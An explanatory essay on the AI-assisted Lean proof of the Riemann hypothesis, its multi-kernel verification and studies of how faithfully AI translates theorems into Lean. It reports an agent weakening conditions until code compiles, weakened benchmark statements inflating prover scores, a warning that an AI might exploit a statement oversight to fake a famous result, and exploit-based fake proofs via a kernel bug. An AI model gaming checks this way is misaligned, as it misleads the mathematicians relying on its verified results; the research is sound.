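| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | the exported proof | not recorded | declined |
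| Lean's kernel, normal and "paranoid" versions | the exported proof | still running | none yet |

Checking the proof with several kernels mattered more than usual because, according to Maier, some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean's interface normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture had reached the kernel's bug by a similar route in July. An exploit in the Riemann proof would have had to fool three kernels: Lean's official one, nanoda and the verified con-leche.

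Somebody still had to interpret the results. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the file because they did not support one of its data types, so Sutherland built a newer con-leche. Lean4lean hit its default time limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the limit. Someone who saw only "declined" and "timeout" might have mistaken these results for rejections. Interpreting them correctly requires familiarity with the software but no knowledge of number theory.

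Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to find the proof, write it and check it. That would be alarming in ordinary refereeing, but it matters much less here because the checkers produce the results, and anyone who doubts Claude's report of them can repeat the work. Sutherland published the exported proof, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. With 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads, con-leche can check it in under four minutes.

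The communities published their certificate about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished. The referees of the Kepler conjecture had given up after years.

### The runs that had not finished

On the morning of November 22, the day after the certificate, some checks were still running. Maier lists the two versions of Lean's kernel that were checking the exported proof and the kernel stage of the main Comparator run. Lean's kernel can use only one thread, so these runs were bound to be slow. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator.

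This appears to conflict with the certificate, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Either somebody had finished a run that Maier did not know about, or the communities were counting the kernel's check of the individual files. The discrepancy matters little to the proof's validity, because the official kernel had already accepted every file on the first evening. The unfinished runs were rechecking the same mathematics in a form that malicious code could not reach.

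By November 22, one full Comparator run had also succeeded on Robin's inequality, a theorem derived from the proof. Like the inequality from Jeffrey Lagarias, it concerns the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers proved it by combining Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code. Their proof has to contain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Comparator should already have put most of Alpöge's argument through a kernel.

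Rubinstein ran the complete test on November 26, on a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. He used Comparator in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof, including the normal and paranoid versions of Lean's own. He could not use Comparator's sandbox on his computing cluster, but Sutherland got the same result in sandboxed runs. Rubinstein lists a full Comparator run for the shorter proof but none for the original, and few people now have a reason to spend days of computing on the longer one.

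### Reading 17 million lines

Nobody could have replaced these checks by reading. At one second per line, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read all 17 million lines, which is well over two years of full-time work. A second is hardly enough to check a line of Lean, and at one minute per line, a single reader would need about 140 years of full-time work.

Dividing the work among many referees would reduce the time each had to spend. But each would certify only one fragment, and somebody would then have to check that the fragments fit together. Alpöge's note would have been little help, since it gives only a piecemeal description of the mathematics.

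Reading the statements is a much smaller job. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines, including the list of axioms, that a person has to read to trust the result, although the reader also depends on the Mathlib definitions behind them.

### Masullo's 940 pages

About an hour and a half after Sutherland's build finished, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he described it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had studied it for months and given extensive comments. Vakil thought it looked good so far and wrote that he had great faith in Conrad's judgement.

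Traditionally, an expert reads a very long proof slowly, the author repairs it, and other mathematicians take it seriously partly because they trust the expert. Conrad and Vakil had meant to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more readers before announcing anything. Alpöge's release made them publish the draft as it was.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reports in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) that readers thought a key calculation might be wrong and that another step did not follow. The part meant to reach the final conclusion held only placeholder text, and the draft neither stated nor proved its central theorem. Masullo, who had worked on it for about 12 years, said he knew it had many errors and had planned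 to spend roughly another year revising it. He maintains that the mathematics is complete and only the writing remains. As of November 25, Conrad said the manuscript was under major revision.

Mathematicians accepted the proof that nobody understood, but they are still waiting for a finished version of Masullo's, which its author presumably understands. The comparison is unfair to Masullo, who never meant to release the draft in this state, but it shows a practical difference between the two formats. A reader may take a while to discover that a 940-page manuscript is missing its central theorem. If the same gap were in a Lean file, printing the axioms would reveal it at once.

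Unlike a kernel's verdict, the AI models' objections still need a person to examine each one and decide whether it is fatal. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, the University of Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari writes that several people had sent him AI analyses pointing to serious errors in Masullo's paper. He did not take them seriously at first sight, because ChatGPT often raises grave objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. Calegari doubts the manuscript anyway because of what he had heard about Masullo's earlier claims, and Quanta Magazine reports that many number theorists were withholding judgement because a previous attempt by Masullo had failed. Masullo's reputation therefore affects how people read his manuscript, whereas Alpöge's may have persuaded people to download his files but had no effect on whether the files passed.

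### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument a great deal, but the first attempts went badly. A volunteer project called rh-trim used automatic tools to delete whatever the final theorems did not need. Jay reports that the volunteers could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that their trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the concluding argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the mathematics that argument relied on, much of which was new to Lean.

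On November 25, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite that he, some colleagues and Claude had produced. The repository, *grh-lean* (lsernau), has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and a readable edition of about 300,000, which includes explanatory notes and a navigation guide.

The compact edition has 76,000 lines, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines, which is still less than 1% of the original. A machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Many more people can now check the proof themselves. In the first days, only people with powerful hardware could compile it, and everyone else had to take their word for it.

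A human referee who had approved 250,000 pages would have had to start again on the rewritten proof, because a new argument can contain new mistakes. With Lean, the same statements and tests were enough. The text of the five statements is identical in the old and new versions, but the two use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both but some lower-level ones were not, and he says that nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. A human expert can settle this small remaining question by looking at what changed in the library.

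The shorter proof is also the first one that a person could plausibly read. At the same rate of one second a line, the compact edition takes 21 hours to read and the readable edition about 83. Jay scales down the 250,000-page draft in proportion to the code and estimates that a prose proof would take just under 1,300 pages. That may well be too low, since compact code packs more mathematics into each line. Even at that length, the proof would be longer than Masullo's manuscript.

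### Explaining the proof

Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. He thinks Conrad has in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. The mathematician Daniel Litt compares mathematics in the age of AI to an infinite library. Calegari borrows this image and suggests that Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this gives Alpöge too little credit, but he stands by his conclusion that "the work on RH can begin" now.

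Conrad's complaint would have been decisive if the proof had been in prose, because readers have no reasonable way to check a 250,000-page argument when its author can't answer questions about it. But Lean could check whether the proof was correct, so Alpöge's lack of understanding delayed only the explanation.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Conrad in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, so they deny that the Lean code is one. By this definition, mathematicians accepted in a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they still don't have a proof of it. The definition gives no reason to doubt the theorem. It also makes the code's status depend on its readers, so the same files could become a proof once enough people understood them.

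That work started on the day of the release, when Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The other two, about the equations of fluid flow, came with papers as well as Lean code. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

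On November 21, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide written with Claude and two other AI systems, and he expanded it to 265 pages the next day. It covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So a reader can follow the end of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Naskręcki's guide similarly maps the difficult first step and links each part to the code, but doesn't prove it in prose.

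The AI start-up Axiom built on the argument within nine days. On November 29 it published *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026), a written paper that extends the method to the zeta functions of other number systems, such as the fractions with √2 added. David Bessis had argued that later mathematicians can't build on unintelligible proofs. Because the paper came from an AI company, it is only weak evidence that human mathematicians can already use the ideas.

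Axiom's result is also less fully machine-checked than Alpöge's. The paper assumes three published results, and Lean has checked only that the main theorems follow from them, so anyone who relies on the extension is also relying on the referees of those three results.

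## How often translated statements say the wrong thing

Mathematicians could rely on the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis because experts had examined it years before anyone proved it. Few formal statements get that much attention. AI systems now write them in bulk for training and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and one at a time for mathematicians who want a result checked. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often translation changes a statement's meaning, and to find the mistranslated ones without having an expert read them all.

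### Ways to mistranslate a theorem

A translator can leave out a hypothesis. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example based on the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.)

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
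```

The last line claims that K contains a point x at which f is at least as large as at every other point y of K. The statement is false because K could be the empty set, which is compact but contains no points. The English version doesn't mention the empty set either, because mathematicians wouldn't think of applying the theorem to it.

A worse mistake is to swap the two halves of the last line, giving `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This means only that for each y there is some x where f is at least as large as it is at y, and x can be y itself. The statement is then true of every function, continuous or not, and has a very short proof.

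Translators also drop parts of a problem. A question from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to determine when the two sides of the inequality are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that several versions of the miniF2F benchmark contain only the inequality. In a fuller version, d stands for the larger side of the inequality (the smaller side is 0), and this condition supplies the missing half:

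```
d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c)
```

It means that equality occurs exactly when the triangle is equilateral. A prover tested on the shorter versions gets full marks for answering half the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe omissions as making a problem easier, but this is true only when the omission is part of what must be proved. Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem more general, and therefore harder to prove or, like the one about maxima, false.

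Another mistake is to state the theorem for the wrong kind of object. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, discuss a theorem from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, in which the numbers that multiply vectors can be real or complex. The translation in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, includes this condition:

```
[InnerProductSpace ℂ V]
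```

The translation uses ℂ, the complex numbers, so it leaves out the real case. The theorem doesn't specify which numbers it covers because Axler set that convention earlier in the book. Experts compiled ProofNet, and the error went unnoticed until another team of experts found it.

If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is about nothing. An earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of counting and arrangement problems, had a question about an infinite word W that repeats every N letters and does not repeat after any smaller number. Slightly simplified, the translator wrote:

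```
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ m < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W m)
```

But m can be 0, and any word matches itself when shifted by 0 letters, so no word satisfies the second condition. A prover can therefore derive a contradiction and use it to prove any conclusion. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the error.

Lean's own conventions cause many other errors. As with the zeta function at 1, Lean has to return some value even when the usual answer doesn't exist or has the wrong type. It therefore accepts both of these:

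```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (2 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

These conventions can make a translated statement false if the translator forgets them. A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 statements, compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, the second set contains everything in the first, plus the number 1. The translator declared everything a natural number, so in Lean b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is 4 or less. The first four values of the second formula should be 2, 1, 2 and 5, but in Lean they are all 5. The translated claim is false because the second set no longer contains 2, which is in the first, and the first set contains the second instead.

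Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The translation also allows n = 0. Mathlib's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, so it can never hold, and the theorem is vacuously true.

### 227 textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), first published in June and revised in October, reports the most careful measurement so far. The study tested eight translators on 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one attempt per statement. Three were models that other teams had trained to translate statements, and two were provers. The last was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that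 could get a draft from one of the specialised translators, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages.

Zhang and colleagues used AI judges to check the translations, because the textbooks have no official Lean versions to compare them with and a theorem can have several correct translations. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original's meaning.

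All the figures below are percentages of the statements each translator received:

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejected for a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
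| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The agent did far better than the others, but although 87% of its statements compiled, only about 58% were correct. About three fifths of the statements that Kimina-Autoformalizer got to compile were wrong, a larger share than the agent's. Many of the specialised models' errors were crude, such as writing "True" in place of a difficult condition.

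Zhang and colleagues also had people check the AI judges. One expert read 70 of the agent's accepted translations and judged 67 faithful. Three reviewers, who did not know the judges' verdicts, then read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the rule. The majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. So the rule rarely accepts a bad translation, but it rejects some good ones. In a third audit, the same reviewers read 59 translations by Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system. They judged 47 (80%) faithful and agreed with the rule on 54.

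No person reviewed the rejected translations of the other seven systems. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run checks in Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them instead, and the last column of the table relies on their review for those systems. On 69 translations that people had already labelled, the two models together missed 10 of the 57 errors, or about one in six.

The human reviewers also made mistakes. One exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity. One reviewer gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the others gave it 5 and 2. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that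 was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b. The reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science and were reading university textbook material, so people who check statements professionally will make such mistakes too.

### Repairing a statement until it compiles

The agent's high compile rate came mostly from Lean's error messages. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with every combination of the three tools. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could use Lean's error messages to try again, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76.

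Feedback raised the compile rate by an average of 49 percentage points across all the combinations, and translations that the judges rejected made up 22 of those points. An error message identifies badly formed code but doesn't show what the theorem was supposed to mean. The agent can often remove the error by simplifying the condition that caused it.

In one statement, a function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it turns every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent translated the second condition to require only that, for every loop in the region, some loop can shrink to a point, and it made no use of the original loop. A loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so the translated condition holds for every function.

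The design of the agent probably made this worse. The agent was instructed to check the meaning before finishing, but the software ended the run as soon as Lean first accepted the code. An agent that had to reread its translation after the code compiled might do better. Letting the agent search Mathlib as well as read error messages cut the number of translations that compiled but were rejected from 76 to 57.

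Users could treat a high number of steps as a sign that a translation may be wrong. Among runs with feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors.

### A judge weaker than the translators

In October, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With one attempt and no tools, 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. It accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own one-attempt translations.

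GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the new models' compiled translations, but when Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those rejections, they found only four translation errors. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and seven to both. For most of the older systems, nearly all such rejections had been real errors, but counting every rejection as an error for Astra and Opus 5.5 would have wrongly put their error rates at 11% to 13%.

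Some of GPT-5.2's grading mistakes can be identified without relying on any reviewer's judgment. It gave two identically worded translations scores of 10 and 2. In nine cases, it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two statements equivalent.

GPT-5.2 hadn't become a worse judge, but its rejections had become much less informative, for the same reason that most positive results in tests for a rare disease are false alarms. Suppose that a fraction e of the compiled translations are wrong, and that the judge accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction f of the right ones. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

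e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If an AI judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how many translations are bad. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of them along with 70 of the 700 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors, and anyone who follows up on them will mostly be rereading correct translations. The grading bottleneck remains in that case because the judge has not improved along with the translations.

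The four errors make up about 1% of the new models' compiled translations, but the true error rate could be higher. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped judge its own translations, and both models may have been trained on these public textbooks. The statements also include no research-level mathematics. Even so, for university textbook statements, the best translators are now much more reliable than the 58% figure for the GPT-5.2 agent suggests.

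### Why other measurements look worse

Other published error rates vary widely, partly because they describe different translators. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh examined 400 outputs from one translator and reported that 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis had at least one error in meaning. They don't name the translator, so it is hard to know whether this rate still applies to anything people use.

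The mathematician Igor Rivin tested Aristotle in March 2026 on 823 problems from a classic analysis collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. According to *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), Aristotle produced complete, compiled proofs for 97.6% of the problems but stated only 67.3% of them correctly. One problem is to prove that any whole number can be weighed in exactly one way using weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed in either pan of a balance. Aristotle proved that every number can be weighed but omitted the requirement that there be only one way to do it.

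Rivin's figure is lower than the 80% that human reviewers found for Aristotle in Zhang and colleagues' audit, but the two tests used different problems. Rivin also counts as failures the cases in which Aristotle proved some supporting results but never stated the theorem. Users would notice a missing theorem more easily than a subtle mistranslation, and running Comparator with a trusted statement would catch both. Rivin doesn't explain who or what judged the translations, and his post advertises his own translation service, for which he reports 97.4%.

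The lowest figures come from the most advanced material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, examples, exercises and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. The best translator got 9.8% of the statements right, and the best result for definitions was 16.7%. The best model got only 2.6% right on about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of other definitions.

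In most of these failures the code didn't compile, so they weren't misleading. The translator that scored best on statements produced code that compiled for only 19% of them, and about half of those translations were faithful. Patel and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, so we can infer little from the results about how Astra or Opus 5.5 would do. An AI judge graded the translations, and in a separate test on 200 items from the same textbooks, it matched human labels for only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions. The figures are good evidence that graduate-level translation was hard for these models, but small differences in score mean little.

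### Faulty benchmarks

Mistranslations also distort the scores that developers report for their provers, since most benchmarks for provers are translations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of them: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other teams have corrected, split and copied these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 versions, with about 10,300 statements in total. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a machine-checkable certificate.

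The findings are not an error rate, even though there are nearly half as many findings as statements. Most are warnings, typically that the checker could not prove that a divisor in a statement is never zero. The team examined 55 warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. One statement can produce several warnings, and the total includes seven versions of miniF2F, so the same problem can count many times.

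Half of the 398 certified findings are axioms declared in a single benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file is a serious flaw, because a prover can cite it without proving it, but it isn't a mistranslation. Most of the rest are statements that are false or have contradictory hypotheses. The checkers can't certify that a true statement is weaker than the original problem, so they miss errors like the olympiad question translated without its second half.

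Ammanamanchi and colleagues then measured how correcting faulty statements changes provers' scores. They chose 20 statements with certified faults and repaired them by hand. The originals were impossible to prove, and the two provers tested had solved none of them. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so faults like these make a prover look worse than it is.

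Weak translations instead raise the provers' pass rates, which fell when the team replaced weakened ProofNet statements with the versions in ProofNet#, a corrected edition. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that a benchmark is sound. Developers often don't report which version of a benchmark they used, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

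A surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of number 124 in a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then.

### Finding unfaithful statements

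Mohammad and Sheikh compared several ways of detecting bad translations. They took correct Lean statements and introduced errors by rule, such as dropping a hypothesis or swapping the order of "for all" and "there exists". They adjusted each method to wrongly flag about 3% of the good translations. Checking whether the statement compiled caught 11% of the bad ones, and attempting to prove the statement caught 41%. A failed proof attempt is a weak signal, because the statement may be correct but hard to prove.

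Searching for counterexamples gives more certain results. One of the checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote tries concrete values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, to find a case that satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion. Another tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other. If either succeeds, the theorem is certainly faulty as stated, and nobody has to judge what its author meant. But the counterexample search doesn't work on statements about abstract spaces, and it can't detect that a true statement is too weak. It found 79 counterexamples in the whole audit.

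In **back-translation**, an AI model turns the Lean statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This caught 59% of the errors in Mohammad and Sheikh's test. But the English version can hide the convention that caused the mistake. The FormalMath formula b² − 4b + 5, for example, would come back unchanged and look correct, even though the minus sign means something different in Lean. The method did worst on errors involving the wrong type of number, catching only 40% of them.

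If a theorem already has a trusted translation, a prover can test whether a new one is equivalent by trying to derive each from the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations, where an expert had confirmed one of each pair and their rule had accepted the other. The prover proved 113 pairs equivalent. It failed on the other 70, which could mean that the statements differ or only that the prover stopped too soon. The method can't check the first translation of a theorem, since there is nothing to compare it with.

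A proof of equivalence can also be misleading. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because a proof of one also proves that the other implies it. The theorem about maxima and its trivial version with the quantifiers swapped are both provable, so Lean can prove them equivalent. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would write. By that definition, the trivial version would count as faithful.

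To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. Mohammad and Sheikh's test instead gives the prover only 30 seconds per question, which usually stops it from proving a hard theorem from scratch. This time limit will become less effective as provers improve.

Mohammad and Sheikh's preferred method uses a model to list claims that should follow from the English theorem and others that should imply it. Lean then tests whether the translation has the same relations to those claims. This caught 90% of the errors, while an AI judge that only read both versions caught 63%. But Mohammad and Sheikh designed the claims to expose four kinds of error and then tested the method on those same kinds, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The method still agreed with experts more closely than AI judges did on 384 AI-written translations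 that the experts had labelled as faithful or not.

One of the paper's examples shows how the method can fail. Under the original theorem, a structure-preserving map between groups that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The method passed the translation, and Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change as a difference of convention that doesn't affect what can be proved.

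The translated statement is false. One counterexample maps the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, combined by addition, to the numbers 0 and 1, combined by taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and everything else to 1. This map preserves the structure and sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. A separate check, which compares the types in the translation with the expected ones, flagged the mismatch.

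**AI judges.** A model that reads the English and the Lean side by side can in principle catch any kind of error, including a translation that is true but too weak. Early judges raised far too many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific types of error in 92 benchmark problems, it found 91% of the known ones, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It could help experts decide what to read first, but couldn't replace them. A second judge may add little. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the two models may well have made the same mistakes.

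Newer judges are much better at deciding whether a translation is faithful. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 460 translations in which experts had marked which English phrases corresponded to which pieces of Lean, and where the two disagreed. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful ones, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The scoring somewhat understates its performance, since a model that covers two defects in one remark gets credit for one. Still, a translator who corrected everything Astra pointed out would often have an unfaithful statement and need another round of checking.

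Astra also rarely identified cases where it had too little information to decide. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from 85 items, so that whether the translation was right depended on a convention that was no longer shown. Astra identified the problem in 28.2% of cases and otherwise guessed. When the researchers supplied text that settled the convention one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. A judge of translations therefore needs the definitions and conventions behind a theorem, which can fill many pages in advanced mathematics.

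## How much a person must read to know what a theorem says

To check a formal statement, a reader has to know what every term in it means. The work depends mainly on how many definitions the statement relies on and whether anyone has already checked them. Conjectures about sequences of whole numbers are among the easiest to check. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of such sequences, rates them as fairly hard to mistranslate, because most involve only integers and elementary operations. At the other extreme, some theorems can't be stated in Lean until somebody writes thousands of lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis is in between, because its formal statement is only one sentence long but includes a sophisticated function.

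### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Artificial Wasteland quotes Mathlib's sentence in full. Lightly rewritten, with its conditions in a different order, it looks like this:

```
∀ s : ℂ,
  riemannZeta s = 0 →
  s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line lets s be any complex number. The next three lines are conditions on s, and the last is the conclusion that s has real part 1/2.

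The first condition is that s is a zero of the zeta function, and the third excludes the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without the third condition, −2 would be a counterexample, and Artificial Wasteland includes a Lean proof that the resulting statement is false. The formula uses k + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. With −2k instead, the condition would also exclude s = 0. This would be harmless because ζ(0) is −1/2, but a reader would need to know that.

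Even the meaning of 1/2 in the conclusion depends on a convention. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 1/2 would be 0. Here s.re is a real number, so Lean treats 1/2 as a real number too, and it means one half.

The version that David Loeffler first announced lacked the condition s ≠ 1, so its truth depended on the arbitrary value of Mathlib's zeta function at 1. Loeffler and Stoll trace that value through Mathlib's definition of zeta, which has three steps:

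1. Define, by an integral, a function Λ₀(s) that has a value for every complex number s.
2. Let Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. Let ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2), with a correction at s = 0. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers.)

At s = 1, the last term in step 2 is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0. In step 3, π^(1/2) and Γ(1/2) are both √π, so they cancel. This leaves

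ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1 = (γ − ln 4π)/2 ≈ −0.98

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If Λ₀(1) had been exactly 1, the value would have been 0 and the announced version would have been false, but Λ₀(1) is about 0.02.

Loeffler and Stoll describe the calculation as "lengthy and quite delicate", and they added a theorem to their project solely to carry it out. Because the value isn't 0, Lean can prove that the hypothesis with the condition s ≠ 1 is equivalent to the hypothesis without it. The condition is still useful because it means later readers don't have to know about the calculation. Loeffler and Stoll also warned that an AI system might exploit an oversight like this one and appear to settle a famous conjecture by proving something much easier.

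A reader can confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the usual one without reading its construction, which rests on thousands of lines about Fourier series and related functions. Only one function is differentiable at every complex number except 1 and equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is more than 1. Mathlib has proofs that its zeta function has both properties, so it must agree with the usual one everywhere except at 1. The theorem's statement excludes 1, so the function's value there doesn't affect what the theorem says.

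The release's statements about Dirichlet L-functions are just as sensitive to detail. One of them covers only zeros with `0 < s.re`. It would be false with ≤ in place of <, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. A reader has to know this already, because nothing in the code indicates it.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, is about smooth spaces defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of such a space's overall shape come from smaller pieces also defined by polynomials. Even the official description, *The Hodge Conjecture* (Deligne, 2022), has to introduce a good deal of notation before stating the conjecture, and it is written for readers who already know what a manifold is.

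In *The Hodge Conjecture*, a thread in the Lean community's online chat, Buzzard (2019) asked how far Lean was from being able to state the problem. "Quite far", replied Sébastien Gouëzel, who had smooth manifolds but no cohomology, the theory that describes the features of shape the conjecture concerns. By November 2026 somebody had proposed a formal statement for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. Xena reports that the statement relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which still lacks the map from each algebraic piece of a shape to its cohomology class. At one minute per line, reading them would take about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. The true figure is probably lower, because some of these lines are presumably proofs, which Lean's kernel checks and a reader can skip.

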